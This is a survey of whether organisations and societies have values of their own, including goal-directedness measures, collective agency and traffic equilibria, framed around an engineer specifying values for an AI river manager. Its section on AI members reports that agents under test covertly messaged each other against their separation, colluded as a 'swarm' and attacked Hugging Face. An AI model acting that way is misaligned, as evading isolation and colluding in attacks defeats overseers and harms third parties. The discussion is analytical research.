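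The main weakness of this test is that it relies on strong assumptions. Kenton and colleagues guarantee a correct answer only if agents choose optimally in every situation, break ties consistently, and learn of every change. The experimenter must also be able to make each variable depend on its causes in any way she likes. Under weaker conditions the method can still find real decisions, but it may also identify agents that aren't there. An engineer can't re-dig a valley's canals in every possible way to see how the growers vote, so she would have to rely on changes that happen anyway, such as new laws and droughts, or ask people what they would do.

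### Measuring how strongly a system pursues a goal

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) point out that Kenton and colleagues' test gives only a yes or no, and requires a researcher to label by hand which variables describe events and which describe the rules behind them. They propose a numerical measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), where entropy is a measure of randomness.

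The observer begins by proposing a utility function. A system pursuing it could be anything from hopeless to perfect, so for each level of success she works out the policy that reaches that level and is otherwise as random as possible. The randomness keeps her from building in assumptions beyond the goal and how well the system pursues it. She then finds which of these policies best predicts the system's actual choices, and compares its predictions with blind guessing:

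MEG(π) = max over m of E[ln m(d | s) − ln(1/n)]

Here π is the system's own policy, m is one of the observer's model policies, d is the choice made in situation s, n is the number of options, and E is the average over the situations and choices that π produces. If the system makes several decisions, the observer adds up the differences.

In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse sees whether the cheese is to its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. Each of the observer's model policies moves towards the cheese with a fixed probability, and the one that predicts the mouse best uses 0.8. Its average score is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, while giving each direction equal probability scores ln 0.5 = −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). A mouse that always moved towards the cheese would have a MEG of 0.69, the maximum for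 one choice between two options, and a mouse that moved at random would have a MEG of 0.

The score measures the strength of the evidence. Over ten such choices the scores add up to about 1.9, which means the record is typically about seven times as probable if the mouse is pursuing cheese as if it is moving at random. Larger problems give more opportunity for evidence, so raw scores aren't comparable across systems. If the growers' association votes once a year on whether to open the gates, it can score at most 6.9 over ten years, while a river manager that makes the same choice every day could score over 2,500 in that time.

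Doubling every number in the utility function leaves MEG unchanged, which is useful because the scale of a utility function is arbitrary. Reversing the function's sign doesn't change it either, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 for wanting it. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by saying that they are measuring how unlikely the mouse's result is to be an accident. They add that one could give a negative score to any policy that does worse than chance. The association that votes for watered crops every dry summer would then score negatively for wanting them ruined. But this would exclude the perverse reading only because the engineer had decided in advance that doing consistently badly at something counts against wanting it.

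If the observer doesn't know the goal, she can search a class of utility functions and take the highest score. The result depends heavily on which outcomes these functions are about. If they can be about the system's own actions, any system that acts predictably gets a perfect score for the goal of acting exactly as it does. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues see little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes. If the functions leave out an outcome that the system pursues, the score may be misleadingly low. For example, an engineer who tests the association only for its interest in harvests could miss a strong interest in its legal claim.

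An experiment by MacDermott and colleagues shows how a search can find the wrong goal. In a grid of 4 by 10 squares, an agent tries to reach a goal in one corner while wind pushes it towards a cliff. They enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four and measured the best policy each time. The score for the real goal fell as the goal grew, because a larger goal is easier to reach by accident. But the score from a search over many goals stayed high, because the agent headed for the nearest goal squares and so looked as if it wanted only those. Similarly, an association that would accept any of several water schedules, but always asks for the most convenient one, could look as if it insisted on that one.

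A theorem in the same paper implies a similar problem with telling means from ends. If a system's decisions are connected to an outcome only through an intermediate variable, the system scores at least as high for that variable as for the outcome. Suppose the votes and the weather affect the harvest only through how wet the fields are. The association will then score at least as high for wet fields as for harvests. If the engineer gave the river manager the goal with the highest score, the manager might keep the fields wet after the growers had switched to a crop that needs dry fields. Cutting the link between wet fields and harvests, as in Kenton and colleagues' experiments, could show which of the two the association cares about.

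MEG also depends on where the system is in its environment, so two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one different choice at the start takes them to different places. A record of past behaviour isn't enough to measure MEG, because the observer has to be able to try out various policies in that environment. For a river, the observer would have to rely on a simulation.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, argue that the most rigorous definitions are hard to compute in realistic settings. They propose a simpler ratio, which doesn't require the observer to name a goal:

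G(π) = P(π | someone drew a goal at random and pursued it well) / P(π | someone drew a policy at random)

Xu and Rivera estimate the ratio by generating policies in both ways and training a classifier to tell them apart. In 10,000 small random decision problems, the most useful clue was whether a policy stayed in the same place, which goal-based policies did less often. They also trained versions of LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from Meta, with feedback on one word fragment per text, on ten, or on all of them, as a rough substitute for rare and frequent rewards. A classifier using the models' internal activity could order these versions by how much feedback they had received, even when the models had been trained on a different set of maths problems. This is early evidence that such a classifier can detect differences in training. It doesn't show that the models with rarer feedback pursue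 goals more strongly, because Xu and Rivera assume this connection in choosing the substitute. Even from a perfect version of the ratio, an engineer would learn only that the association pursues some goal, not which one.

### When can one agent stand in for many?

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) extends this kind of test to groups. It counts a group as an agent if a model with a single agent predicts how the group responds when someone changes its circumstances. The group doesn't need a leader, and its members don't have to want the same things.

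The tool they use is causal abstraction, which specifies when a simple causal model faithfully summarises a detailed one. In the river valley, the detailed model might contain ten farmers and their votes, while the simple one contains only an association that decides about the gates. The engineer needs two translations. One, τ, turns the farmers' votes into the association's decision. The other, ω, turns any change in the farmers' circumstances, such as a subsidy for dry crops, into a change in the association's. If V stands for what happens in the detailed model and V* for what happens in the simple one, the simple model is a valid abstraction when, for every permitted change i,

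P(τ(V) | do(i)) = P(V* | do(ω(i)))

The engineer can work out how each farmer reacts to the subsidy and then add up the votes. Or she can translate the subsidy into a change in what the association wants and work out what a single agent with those wants would do. If both methods always give the same answer, she can treat the association as one agent without losing any information about the gates. It isn't enough for the single-agent model to match past votes, because the two methods might give different answers as soon as the subsidy starts.

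Jørgensen and colleagues apply this to a puzzle about actor-critic systems, a common design in reinforcement learning. The actor chooses actions to get a high prediction from the critic, which tries to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring. Neither is trying to get a high reward, yet the system as a whole clearly seems to be. Kenton and colleagues had shown that a researcher who treats only the critic as an agent would wrongly conclude that the system isn't trying to influence the reward. They had also drawn a simpler model with one agent that does seek reward but, according to Jørgensen and colleagues, gave no argument for it.

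Suppose two states give average rewards of 0.9 and 0.2. Action A leads to the better state 80% of the time, and action B leads there 30% of the time. An accurate critic predicts 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76 for A and 0.41 for B, so the actor chooses A. If someone swaps the rewards of the two states, the predictions become 0.34 and 0.69, and the actor switches to B. A single agent that simply maximised reward would also choose A before the swap and B after it. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the choices match under any change to the rewards or to the effects of the actions, so the one-agent model is a valid abstraction. But it leaves out the critic, so it gives no prediction for what happens if someone tampers with the critic.

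They also prove that if every member of a group follows a policy that never changes, the group can't be what they call a non-trivial agent, meaning one that adapts its policy to at least some changes in its circumstances. For example, ten farmers who vote by fixed rules don't become an adaptive agent by forming an association. The association could still qualify if the boundary includes the process by which the farmers revise their rules, just as the thermostat qualifies when its designers are included.

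The proof requires that every change in the simple model corresponds to a possible change in the detailed one, and that the simple model doesn't lump together situations that differ in the detailed one. For example, suppose the farmers always open the gates in hot dry summers and never in cool dry ones, but the simple model records only that a summer was dry. If the share of dry summers that are hot rises from 50% to 90%, the association will seem to have become much keener on opening the gates, although no farmer has changed a rule. Jørgensen and colleagues present the result as a first example of its kind and don't yet have a general account of when adaptive members form an agent.

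A group whose members share a goal doesn't necessarily behave as one agent. In an example adapted from theirs, two farmers each choose between an old irrigation schedule and a new one. Both get 2 if both choose the new schedule, 1 if both keep the old one, and 0 if they choose differently. A single agent in charge of both farms would choose the new schedule. But if both farmers are on the old schedule, neither gains by switching alone, so they may stay there. Treating them as one agent fails here because the two-farmer model has two stable outcomes and the one-agent model has only one. It succeeds if each farmer chooses expecting the other to adapt to her choice. Whether the two farmers form one agent therefore depends on how each reasons about the other.

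The opposite can happen too, as Jørgensen and colleagues show with a simulation in which people who disagree behave as one agent. Five countries with 1,000 citizens in total each vote on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is

aq − bq² − dQ²

where q is her own country's pollution and Q is the total for all five. The numbers a, b and d differ between citizens, so some gain more from pollution and some mind it more. Jørgensen and colleagues then reduced what individual citizens gain from pollution, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculated how each country's vote would change. Finally, they tried to predict the same results from a model with only five agents, the countries, each with a utility function of the same form. A neural network learned from 1,000 simulated changes how to translate citizens' preferences into a country's, and they tested it on 500 new ones.

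They repeated this for three voting rules. Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting, citizens report their preferences, payments make honest reporting their best strategy, and the country chooses the level with the highest total utility. Under median voting, the middle vote wins. Under a random dictator, a randomly chosen citizen decides. The table compares the errors of the five-agent model with those of a simple forecast that nothing would change.

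| Voting rule | Error with countries as agents | Error if nothing changes | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

The first result is less impressive than it looks because a country that maximises the sum of its citizens' utilities is an agent of the assumed kind by construction. It adds up functions of the form aq − bq² − dQ², and the sum has the same form. The small remaining error comes from the neural network's imperfect learning. Median voting is the better test because no formula guarantees that a country governed by its middle vote acts like an agent with such a utility function, and the model still predicted such a country well.

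Under a random dictator, the outcome depends on who wins the draw, which is information the model doesn't have. Jørgensen and colleagues supplied one of the model's parameters from the citizens' actual preferences, and it still did worse than assuming no change. Such a country can still act on goals on any given day, because each dictator pursues her own preferences, and an observer who knew her name could predict the result. The citizens were the same in all three cases, so the differences show how much a group's agency can depend on how it makes decisions. With the same ten farmers as members, the growers' association might pass the test while its board decides by majority and fail it after a change in its constitution.

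Jørgensen and colleagues describe the simulation as a proof of concept and chose simple assumptions over realistic ones. The simulated citizens all have utility functions of the same shape, with parameters drawn from fairly narrow ranges, and they always vote in their own interest. Real voters form factions and change what they care about, and the simulation can't show how well the model would work for them.

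### Prediction and moral standing

All these tests measure how well goals predict behaviour, not whether a system matters for its own sake. A system can matter despite scoring zero, or score well without mattering in itself. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system always scores zero for a goal it can't influence. A fish stranded in a shrinking pool can't affect the water level, so it scores zero for wanting more water, although it will die without it. The countries under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting fit the one-agent model exactly, but each country's utility function is just the sum of its citizens' functions, so the fit gives no reason to think that the country matters in addition to its citizens.

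The researchers mostly built these tests to detect danger. Jørgensen and colleagues worry that several simple AI systems might together form an agent with goals that none of them has alone. If a test revealed such an agent, they would want to control it, and nobody would treat the result as a reason to serve its goals. Even if the growers' association passes these tests, the engineer has to explain why its goals deserve weight beyond those of the ten farmers before she tells the river manager to serve it.

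## Do organisations have values of their own?

If an organisation has values of its own, they can differ from those a poll of its members would show. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that well-organised groups do hold such attitudes. They start from the discursive dilemma, a voting puzzle in which a group contradicts itself by adopting the majority opinion of its members on every question.

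### A board that contradicts itself

Suppose the three board members of the growers' association have to decide whether to buy extra water. They all agree that buying it makes sense only if the drought will last all summer (p) and the water would save the crop (q).

| | p: the drought will last | q: extra water would save the crop | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Treasurer | Yes | No | No |
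| Secretary | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's views are consistent. The treasurer, for example, rejects "p and q" because she rejects q. But the majority accepts p, accepts q, and rejects "p and q". A river manager that inferred the association's views from these three votes would have a reason to buy the water and a reason not to.

Changing the voting rule doesn't help, because List and Pettit proved that no rule can meet four conditions at once when a group of two or more people votes on connected questions like these.

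| Condition | What it requires | One way to give it up |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | The rule works for every combination of consistent opinions | Use the rule only in groups whose opinions line up in a convenient way |
| Collective rationality | The group answers every question, without contradiction | Take no position when members disagree |
| Anonymity | Every member counts equally | Let the chair decide everything |
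| Systematicity | The group's answer to a question depends only on members' answers to it, and in the same way for every question | Vote on p and q, and derive the rest |

The proof is short for a board of three. If members count equally and the rule treats all questions alike, the board's answer on a statement can depend only on how many members accept it. Here p, q and "not both" each have two supporters, so the board must accept all three statements or reject all three. Accepting them is contradictory. Rejecting them is too, because the board must answer every question and would therefore have to accept "not p", "not q" and "p and q". The same problem arises for every larger odd number of members. An even-numbered group can split evenly on p, and then p and "not p" have equal support and must get the same answer, which is also contradictory.

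A group that wants to stay consistent therefore has to give up one of the conditions, and List and Pettit think the fourth is usually the best candidate. If the board votes only on p and q and draws the conclusion from the results, the association buys the water, although two of its three members think it shouldn't. The association could even buy water that every board member thinks it shouldn't buy. This happens if the purchase also depends on whether the association can afford it and each member rejects a different one of the three requirements, because each requirement then passes by two votes to one.

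List and Pettit also describe a less mechanical method. Members vote on one question at a time and check each result against the group's earlier decisions. When they find a conflict, they discuss which answer to revise. A person who notices that her opinions clash does much the same. The group's opinions still depend entirely on what its members think and do, but nobody can work out its opinion on a question just by asking the members about that question.

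The puzzle concerns judgments, but the argument also applies to values. A board can vote on statements such as "we should protect the soil" and "we should keep fees low", and these can conflict with its spending decisions in the same way. The proof shows only that a group must sometimes depart from its members' majority opinions to stay consistent, and many boards leave contradictions in their minutes for years.

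The association's view also depends heavily on its by-laws. If the board voted only on the conclusion, the same three people with the same opinions would not buy the water. The association's view is still real, since a person's conclusions also depend on how she reasons. But an engineer who wants to know what the association values has to read its by-laws as well as survey its members.

### Reasons that belong to the corporation

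The philosopher Peter French had reached a similar conclusion from the way companies make decisions, in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979). In his account, a corporation has an internal decision structure made up of an organisational chart, which determines who decides what, and rules for recognising when a decision counts as the corporation's. In Fourie's summary, this structure combines the intentions and acts of individuals into a corporate decision, so an observer can truthfully describe what happened as something the corporation meant to do.

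French imagines three executives deciding whether their oil company should join a uranium cartel. They have reports from departments across the company, and they vote to join. Each might have a private motive, and one might have taken a bribe. If the decision went through the proper channels and fits company policy, French thinks we can still say that the company joined for its own reason, such as higher profits, even if none of the executives voted for that reason.

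According to Fourie, the most sustained objection came from the philosopher Manuel Velasquez. He argued that actions always originate in a corporation's members, and that the corporation only carries out their intentions, though it also shapes them. He later distinguished two kinds of intention. A person has intentions in the full sense because they exist in her conscious mind. A corporation has them only in an "as-if" sense, either by analogy with people or because someone, such as a court, has declared that it will treat the corporation as if it had them.

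List replies, in Fourie's summary, that the social sciences explain the behaviour of firms, courts and states by treating them as goal-directed, and couldn't make sense of it otherwise. This applies Dennett's test for real patterns to institutions. The test works best when an institution's conduct stays steady while its people change. If the growers' association keeps defending its legal claim to water under four successive chairs and through a complete turnover of staff, "the association wants to keep its claim" explains more than a list of what each chair wanted.

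Treating the association as if it had goals is enough to forecast its votes. Velasquez's objection matters more for whether anyone can owe the association something, since many people think an entity must have a conscious mind to be owed anything.

### Firms that never settle what they want

Economists once described a firm as a single decision-maker that maximises profit. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March described it as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers and customers who want different things. These parties bargain over policies as well as money, and the bargaining produces targets, typically for production, inventory, sales, market share and profit. Nobody checks whether all the targets can be met together, and often they can't.

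Cyert and March explain how a firm can work like this without breaking up. Each department handles its own part of the problem. The firm tries to reach an acceptable level on each target and then stops, so it rarely has to trade one target against another. It also deals with targets one at a time, as complaints come in. In good years, spare resources, which Cyert and March call slack, keep everyone satisfied enough to stay.

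Suppose the irrigation company has promised farmers that it will deliver 95% of water orders on time, and has promised its accountants that it will keep pumping costs within a budget. In spring the farmers complain about late water, and the company runs the pumps whatever the cost. In autumn the auditor complains about the electricity bill, and the company cuts back on pumping and lets orders run late. The first decision puts delivery above cost and the second reverses that order, so a single value function can fit both only if it includes a term for who complained last.

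This is dangerous in practice even if the engineer reads each target correctly. The company had agreed only that 95% of orders should arrive on time. A river manager told to maximise punctual deliveries would push towards 100% and spend money that the accountants never agreed to.

Firms may still have values of their own even if Cyert and March's account is right. Bargains within a firm become budgets and precedents that people treat as fixed, which makes the firm's conduct fairly predictable from year to year. People also have conflicting goals and attend to whichever is most pressing. The difference between firms and people may be one of degree, but it undermines the assumption that a company has a complete ranking of outcomes that someone could write down.

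### What small groups do in the laboratory

Experiments can compare groups with individuals more directly. *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions* (2012), Gary Charness and Matthias Sutter's review of many such experiments, found that groups usually reason better than individuals and come closer to the self-interested decision-maker of economics textbooks.

One experiment, by Charness, Edi Karni and Dan Levin, used a well-known question about a woman called Linda. Participants read that she was outspoken and cared about discrimination, then chose whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but many people choose it. The table shows roughly how many did so, depending on whether they worked alone or could consult others, and whether a correct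 answer earned money.

| | Alone | With one other person | With two others |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment for a correct answer | 58% | 48% | 26% |
| Payment for a correct answer | 33% | 13% | 10% |

Discussion clearly helps, presumably because one person who sees the point can explain it to the rest. But this is evidence of how people reason together, and little evidence of whether a group wants anything. In another experiment, each side picked a number from 0 to 100, and the number closest to two-thirds of the average won. Groups of three did no better than individuals in the first round, but they learned faster in later ones.

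Trust games bear more directly on values. One player can send money to another, the experimenter triples it, and the recipient decides how much to return. Groups of three sent less than individuals and returned about as much, so the same kind of people seem to act on different priorities when they decide together. That might show that the group has its own values, but it might equally show that members feel less embarrassed about being cautious in a group, or that one wary member can persuade the others.

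We can't infer much about companies from these results. The groups typically had two or three members, often students who had just met, and they worked together for an hour or so. Members usually earned the same amount from the group's decision, which removes the conflict that Cyert and March put at the centre of the firm. The groups also had no departments, no precedents and no staff bound by an earlier bargain. Still, the results make it harder to claim that groups are always less coherent than their members.

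### Agents made of agents

An engineer with a value function for each farmer and meeting minutes for the association can't easily compare the two. In a 2024 post written as a conversation with Claude, the AI safety researcher Kulveit called for a mathematical theory of "hierarchical agency", in which agents are made up of other agents, as a state is made up of its citizens. He is interested in cases where the intentional stance is useful for both the whole and its parts, and he says he doesn't yet have a satisfactory answer to what distinguishes a real "superagent" from a crowd.

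One of Kulveit's requirements is that the theory describe the group and its members as the same kind of mathematical object. Claude contrasted a theory in which OpenAI and its employees are all agents with one in which the employees are agents and the company is something else, such as a contract. The first sort of theory could also be applied one level up, to an industry made of companies. Kulveit also wants each level to be able to have its own beliefs and goals about other levels, as when a corporation wants its employees to be more loyal. He compares the situation to the time before game theory, when generals and gamblers knew a lot about conflict but had no common mathematics for it. Ideally, he would like the theory to express what it means for a whole to be kind to its parts.

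Several readers objected to the requirement in the comments. One suggested treating agency as a spectrum, since humans are fairly good examples of agents, while mobs, corporations and countries are less so. The same reader noted that groups form, merge and dissolve all the time, whereas standard models assume a fixed set of agents. Another warned, by analogy with physics, that the rules can change completely from small scales to large ones, so a theory that treats every level alike may fail. A third doubted the idea even for individuals, arguing that it isn't very useful to describe one human mind as many agents. A reader also objected to the name "hierarchical", since a theory can be hierarchical even if its levels all work differently. That reader preferred "coalitional", because coalitions usually contain smaller coalitions.

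Another comment on Kulveit's post sketched a toy model in which a decision counts as intentional if some combination of beliefs and goals makes it the single best choice. If two players each toss a coin to choose a move, each player's decision can be intentional, because each may believe that the other would exploit any predictable move. Their joint decision is not intentional, because no goal makes a random joint outcome the single best choice.

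Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, offer one formal theory that meets the same-type requirement. They built it for neural networks, but the mathematics applies to any group that fits their definitions. An agent is a set of probabilities over possible outcomes, and it favours the outcomes it considers likely. Its utility for outcome o is log Pᵢ(o), where Pᵢ(o) is the probability that agent i gives to o. The group is also a set of probabilities, which comes from multiplying those of its members:

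P(o) = (1/Z) · P₁(o)^β₁ · P₂(o)^β₂ · … · Pₙ(o)^βₙ

The weights β₁ to βₙ add up to 1 and determine each member's influence, while Z makes the group's probabilities add up to 1. This is called logarithmic pooling. A member gains from joining if its expected utility is higher under the group's probabilities than under its own:

E_P[log Pᵢ] > E_Pᵢ[log Pᵢ]

Lee and colleagues are interested in groups that raise every member's expected utility. Suppose two farmers choose between three watering plans. Both give plan A a 90% probability. The first gives B 9% and C 1%, and the second does the reverse. With equal weights, the group gives A 93.75%, and B and C about 3% each. Each farmer's expected utility rises from −0.358 to −0.318, because their disagreement about B and C largely cancels out and the plan they both favour becomes more likely.

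If there are only two outcomes, two members who differ can never both gain. Suppose one farmer gives "open the gates" a probability of 60% and another gives it 90%. If they have equal weights, the group gives it about 79%. The first farmer gains, because her favoured outcome has become more likely, and the second loses. The group's probability always falls between the two members' probabilities, so at least one of them loses. Averaging the members' probabilities fails too, however many outcomes there are. Lee and colleagues explain that averaging is like letting a randomly chosen member decide, the same arrangement that made a country unpredictable in Jørgensen and colleagues' simulation.

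With three or more outcomes and logarithmic pooling, groups of any size can exist in which every member gains. But for some collections of agents, no choice of weights will make all of them better off. A gain for a member also doesn't guarantee a gain for each of its parts. A town might gain from joining a valley council while one of its factions loses by it. If the engineer replaces the town with its factions and divides the town's weight among them in the right way, the council's probabilities stay the same.

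The implications for a real association are less clear. Lee and colleagues prove that any agent can be split into any number of different subagents, so finding one such split doesn't show that an organisation is made up of those parts. Linking what an agent expects to what it wants makes much more sense for a network trained to predict text than for a farmer, who may be 90% sure of a drought and dread it. Many effective organisations also don't meet the standard for harmony, which requires everyone to gain. An association can pursue its goals steadily even if it outvotes the same two farmers every year.

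### Can anyone wrong a company?

If the engineer concludes that the association is an agent with goals of its own, List and Pettit would agree with her but deny that this gives it claims of its own. They think a group agent can have duties, because it can understand what is at stake in a choice and control what it does, but that its rights should depend on what is good for the people it affects, both members and outsiders. On this view, the river manager should honour the association's water contract because farmers and their suppliers have made plans that rely on it.

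French drew the opposite conclusion in 1979. He argued that if corporations are moral persons, they can have whatever rights and duties moral persons normally have. Kenneth Silver made a more recent case in *Can a Corporation be Worthy of Moral Consideration?* (2019). Even philosophers who believe in corporate agency, he observed, usually deny that we owe corporations anything beyond what we owe their members, and he thinks this combination is hard to defend. Common accounts of what makes something matter morally appeal to capacities such as having goals and acting for reasons. Anyone who attributes these capacities to corporations needs to explain why they count in a person but not in a company.

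List argues in *What Is It Like to Be a Group Agent?* (2018) that group agents, such as companies, probably have no conscious experience, partly because information is much less integrated in an organisation than in a brain. If only conscious beings matter for their own sake, then most organisations probably don't. But someone who thinks that frustrating a goal is bad for the agent that has it, even if the agent feels nothing, could still think that organisations matter for their own sake.

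That second view has consequences few people would accept. As Frank Hindriks points out in *How Autonomous Are Collective Agents?* (2014), if acting autonomously were enough to have the rights people have, corporations would seem to have a right to vote and a right to life. Suppose all ten farmers leave the valley for better jobs, and a court closes the empty association, even though its charter commits it to growing crops there forever. Nobody loses anything. If the association mattered for its own sake, the court would have some reason to keep it going, and it is hard to see what that reason could be.

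Intuitions about one imaginary case can't refute French or Silver, who could say that the reason exists but is weak. But it seems to be up to them to show that it exists. Until someone does, an engineer has good grounds to treat the association's goals as information about what its members have agreed and what others rely on. Giving the goals separate weight could also count the farmers twice.

### When the members are AI systems

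*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) applies List and Pettit's theory to AI systems. It suggests that many systems of roughly human ability could form a group agent, such as a fully automated corporation, whose beliefs and goals differ from those of its members. Such a company might be more unified than a human one because its workers could be copies of a single system. It might also need fewer layers of management, since an AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee. Both could remove much of the bargaining that Cyert and March describe. These are predictions about systems that don't exist yet, and the paper leaves open how much near-identical systems gain by working together.

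In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on security tasks were supposed to work separately but found a way to leave each other messages. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reported that the agents had "built an organization".

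Grinbaum (2026), in *The Hermon Moment*, more cautiously places the collective somewhere between a corporate agent and a mere statistical total. The case for treating it as a unit is that its projects and conventions outlasted individual agents, its members took on different roles, and some of them cited the collective's wishes as reasons for what they did. But it had no stable membership or unified way of reaching decisions, and even the most visible coordinator wasn't the main one in the attack. Grinbaum thinks news reports turned thousands of small exchanges into a story with a single protagonist. By List and Pettit's standard, a group with no common procedure would struggle to notice its own contradictions, let alone repair them.

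Observers also disagree about why the agents helped each other. *When Models Identify as a Swarm* notes that some agents called the group a "swarm", and suggests that this identity may have spread through their messages and led them to put the group first. A reader of that post proposed the simpler explanation that each agent pursued its own task and helped others in the hope of getting help back. The group comes closer to having a goal of its own under the first explanation than under the second, where it resembles a market.

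According to Grinbaum, agents recruited others to run risky experiments for the group's benefit. The recruits had little of their computing budget left and would soon stop, so they couldn't expect many favours in return. This seems to favour the first account. But the recruits also had little to lose, and they may simply have done what another agent asked, as their training encourages. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to vary what the agents stood to gain and see whether they still helped.

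The answer would also affect whom people hold responsible. According to Gizmodo, the neuroscientist Anil Seth objected that describing the agents in human terms could distract from the lax security around the test. Grinbaum similarly worries that once people blame a "rogue collective", those who designed and supervised the system will face fewer questions. French's critics have long made the same complaint about blaming corporations, and it is stronger here because a court can at least seize a corporation's assets.

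## Do societies have a value function?

If a buyer wants the river manager to serve the whole valley, an engineer could infer a value function from the valley's behaviour, as she might from a single farmer's, or she could find out what each person in the valley values and combine the answers. The first method assumes that a society's behaviour reveals a value function, and the second assumes that someone can build one from its members' values. Either assumption could be true without the other, because a society can behave as though it were pursuing something that none of its members wants.

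### What traffic minimises

The economist Arthur Pigou gave the classic example in 1920. Suppose commuters can leave the valley by two roads. The first is wide and always takes an hour. The second is short but narrow, and it takes x hours when a share x of the commuters uses it. If half of them use it, it takes 30 minutes.

Every driver wants to arrive as early as possible. As long as anyone is still on the first road, the second takes less than an hour, so drivers on the first road gain by switching. The traffic settles only when everyone is on the second road and the trip takes everyone an hour. It behaves as if it were minimising

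Φ(x) = x²/2 + 1 − x

The slope of this function is x − 1, which is the second road's travel time minus the first's. So the function falls whenever a driver moves to the quicker road, and it is lowest when everyone has moved. Game theorists call it a potential function. *Routing Games* (2007), a book chapter on selfish driving, introduces this way of studying traffic.

No driver is trying to minimise Φ. Each cares about her own travel time, and the total for all of them is a different function:

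T(x) = x · x + (1 − x) · 1 = x² + 1 − x

| Share on the second road | Φ, which the traffic seems to minimise | T, total travel time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 0.625 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Total travel time is lowest when half the drivers use each road. Those on the first road still take an hour, and those on the narrow road take 30 minutes. If the drivers took turns, everyone would average 45 minutes. Drivers don't split up this way on their own because each one ignores the delay she causes to everyone else on the narrow road.

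An AI system that inferred the drivers' collective values from their behaviour would learn Φ. If it then controlled the traffic lights, it would rate the 45-minute arrangement as worse than the hour-long one, so it would preserve the congestion.

Experiments wouldn't correct this mistake. If workers improved the first road so that it took 0.8 hours, the traffic would settle with 80% of drivers on the second road, which is where a single agent minimising the new potential function would put them. The traffic passes the kind of test that Kenton and colleagues propose, because it adapts when the consequences of its choices change. But total travel time would now be lowest with 40% on the second road, so Φ is still the wrong thing to serve, even though it predicts the traffic very well.

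A toll shows the same gap. Suppose the town charges drivers a fee to use the second road, and they dislike the fee as much as half an hour's delay. They will now split evenly between the roads, because 30 minutes plus the fee is as bad as an hour. An observer who didn't know about the toll would conclude that the drivers' collective values had changed, although every driver still wants what she wanted before.

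Heavy use of something doesn't show that a society is better off with it. In an example Dietrich Braess published in 1968, drivers can take two routes, each made up of a wide road that always takes an hour and a narrow road that takes x hours, where x is the fraction of drivers who use it. They split evenly and need 90 minutes. The town then opens a free shortcut that takes no time and links the two narrow roads. Everyone uses it, both narrow roads fill up, and the trip takes two hours. No driver can save time by avoiding the shortcut, but closing it would save everyone half an hour.

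In both examples, selfish driving takes a third longer than the best arrangement. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved that the gap can't be larger on any network where each road's delay rises in a straight line with traffic. Other groups have no potential function. If half the town wants to dress like the other half, and the other half wants to look different, people never stop changing their clothes, and an observer can't find any function that gradually improves as they do.

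### One consumer in place of millions

Economists have often treated all of a society's consumers as a single "representative individual" whose choices match everyone's choices added together. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, argued that this is unjustified and usually misleading. His first objection is that even if each person's choices are consistent, their combined choices may not be.

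An example with two farmers shows this. Each has 12 coins a year to spend on seed and fertiliser. The first always buys six sacks of seed and spends the rest on fertiliser. The second always buys six sacks of fertiliser and spends the rest on seed. In the first year, a sack of seed costs two coins and a sack of fertiliser costs one. In the second year, seed costs one coin and fertiliser costs two.

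| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First farmer | 6 seed, 0 fertiliser | 6 seed, 3 fertiliser |
| Second farmer | 3 seed, 6 fertiliser | 0 seed, 6 fertiliser |
| Together | 9 seed, 6 fertiliser | 6 seed, 9 fertiliser |
| Cost of the other year's total | 21 of 24 coins | 21 of 24 coins |

Each farmer has simple, stable priorities. But in each year, the two of them together could have bought the other year's total and kept three coins. One person who made these choices would be contradicting herself, because each year she would be paying extra to avoid what she chose in the other. Economists call this a violation of the weak axiom of revealed preference.

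Kirman reports that mathematical economists, beginning with Hugo Sonnenschein and Gérard Debreu in the early 1970s, showed that few properties of ordinary consumers' individual demand carry over to their total demand. Total demand still changes smoothly with prices and depends only on relative prices, and people's purchases and sales still balance in value, but total demand can otherwise behave in almost any way. Economists can guarantee a representative individual by assuming, for example, that everyone has identical tastes and divides spending in the same proportions at any income, but Kirman thinks few would find such assumptions plausible.

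A representative agent that matches society's choices today may stop matching them when a policy changes, since policies usually affect some people more than others. Kirman's example is a limit on how much investors can borrow to buy shares, which constrains only some of them. An economist who uses the old representative to predict the limit's effect gets the wrong answer.

Kirman's most damaging point for value specification is that the representative can match society's choices perfectly, before and after a change, and still prefer situation a to situation b when every person she represents prefers b to a. Michael Jerison constructed the first numerical example in 1984, with two consumers. Pigou's traffic example has a similar defect, since Φ ranks the hour-long commute above an arrangement in which drivers take turns and all save time. An engineer who gave the river manager the representative's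 preferences could make everyone in the valley worse off while predicting their purchases correctly.

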